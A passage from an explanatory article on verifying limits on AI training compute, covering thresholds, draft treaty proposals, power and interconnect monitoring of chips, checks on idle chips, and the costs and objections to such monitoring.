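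A higher threshold would be easier to verify. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations, because the computing used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months. In the better-informed case above, hidden work would then take about three years to reach the threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a developer can stay under these thresholds by building on an existing model or by dividing the training among organisations that report separately. A verifier could then have an accurate count for every chip and still not know how much computing went into the model.

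### Treaties that restrict training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers how states could check that none of them is carrying out a large training run. Inspectors would first locate the chips, then exclude sites that couldn't support such a run and monitor the rest. Each monitored site would record its chips' work. Once inspectors had verified the record, the operator would have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

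According to the paper, training would probably be hard to identify from power use if a state were trying to conceal it. Later experiments are consistent with this, since classifiers detected some kinds of disguised training much less often. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could then record correctly labelled examples.

Limiting the connections between chips might be more dependable. In the paper's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The link is fast enough for the text that a finished model produces, but too slow for the gradients that chips exchange during training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one set of gradients takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A link of one megabyte per second would take almost four and a half hours to send that set, but could carry 250,000 tokens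 per second at four bytes per token.

A limit on communication between groups of chips stops the groups from working together efficiently, but each group can still train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would take more than six years to run 10²⁵ operations but only about 230 days to run 10²⁴. To enforce a training cap of 10²⁴ operations, a verifier would need smaller groups or some way to recognise training within them. Training methods that need less communication would also make the communication limit less effective.

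Baker and colleagues don't rely on any single method. They propose six layers of verification:

1. security features on the chip;
2. devices that record data passing between chips;
3. sensors outside the chip, such as power meters;
4. protected channels for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. intelligence gathering by states.

The paper argues that any one of the six verification layers, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. The first three still need much technical work. The other three need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Combining imperfect layers could still work well. If each layer had a 40% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, the six together would have a 95% chance.

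*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal and the strictest. It is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would cover models well below today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times the permitted number of operations to train.

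Under the draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, so a single unmonitored group poses little risk of breaking the ban. But it could pass the approval threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days, so the treaty could not rely on monitored facilities alone to find every run that needs approval.

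The draft lists power and thermal measurement among the ways to check what chips are doing. On current evidence, these measurements could only supplement other checks. In the earlier example of 10,000 A100s with individual meters, re-running at a known clock speed would still allow 10²⁴ operations to go undetected in 11 days. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips. They want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms so that operators can later do more permitted work with fewer inspections.

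### Confirming that chips are off or idle

A treaty might require operators to switch off some of their chips, or an operator might claim that chips missing from its training records were idle. Claims that chips are off or idle are the easiest to check with a power meter, because almost any useful work would raise the reading.

A chip that is off should draw almost no power. Suppose 10,000 A100s are off and share a meter, and the verifier can only be sure that they draw no more than 1 watt each. Those 10 kilowatts would be enough to run 25 chips at 400 watts each. Inspectors could remove that uncertainty by unplugging the chips and sealing the connectors.

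It is harder to check that chips are idle. In measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, an idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on its state. If the verifier has to accept anything in that range, 10,000 idle chips could draw up to 962 kilowatts. But if the idle chips drew only 62.9 watts each, about 990 of the 10,000, or one in ten, could run at their full 400 watts without pushing the total above that limit.

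The rule could reduce this uncertainty by specifying the idle state. If every chip had to stay in the 62.9-watt state, with a remaining error of 5% either way, the number of working chips that could go unnoticed would fall from about 990 to 185. That assumes other A100s idle at the same power as the one the researchers measured. A shared meter would also measure the power used by the servers' ordinary processors and fans, which would add uncertainty.

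If each chip had its own meter, an operator could no longer hide a few busy chips among many idle ones. It could hide work only by running each chip slowly enough to stay within the idle range, which is 41.2 watts wide including the counter's error. At the 2.53 picojoules per operation measured for part of a language model, 41.2 watts would allow about 16 trillion operations per second, or 5% of an A100's peak. Ten thousand such chips would need almost two years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but only 71 days to reach 10²⁴. Individual meters would provide good evidence of compliance with a rule like the EU's, but weaker evidence of compliance with the draft treaty.

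A timed memory test could strengthen the evidence, and on an idle chip it would take up only memory that the operator isn't using. A clock reading would be much less useful, because an idle chip's clock can keep running at high speed.

### The case against monitoring

The drawbacks depend heavily on the rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up some benefits of AI, end the US lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they believe that racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous, but only people who share that belief will find this persuasive.

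The cost of equipment is a smaller objection. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. If operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, as Petrie and Aarne guess, the monitoring budget would be about $310 to $620 per chip. That might cover a simple power sensor, but it would also have to pay for installation, inspections and the computers the verifier uses to re-run work.

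Confidentiality is a more serious concern for AI companies and states, because re-running work can involve a company's models, data and code. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on computers that both sides have secured, and monitoring only large-scale computing. The risk also depends on the rule. Checking limits on connections between chips requires physical access but not access to code, and a meter on an idle chip reveals almost nothing.

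Distrust between states affects hardware design. A country that buys foreign chips may fear that a built-in limit gives the vendor's government control over its data centres. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. Sensors outside the chip would avoid some of this problem because both sides can inspect them. For mechanisms that can also restrict a chip, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

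They also argue that monitoring could benefit vendors and buyers. If the US could verify how customers use exported chips, it might be able to replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and vendors could sell more. The 2026 rule for H200-class chips is a partial step in this direction. It relaxes a restriction in return for testing and customer checks, but it doesn't include technical monitoring of what the chips do.

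The hardest objection to answer is that an operator could avoid monitored sites by spreading a training run across many small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that states may have to monitor even fairly small data centres for this reason. How small depends on the threshold for training compute. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁵ operations in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, while 10²⁴ takes about 290, which would fit into 19 groups of the size the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

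A meter can't help with chips the verifier doesn't know about. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chip manufacturing could become less concentrated before the necessary monitoring technology is ready.
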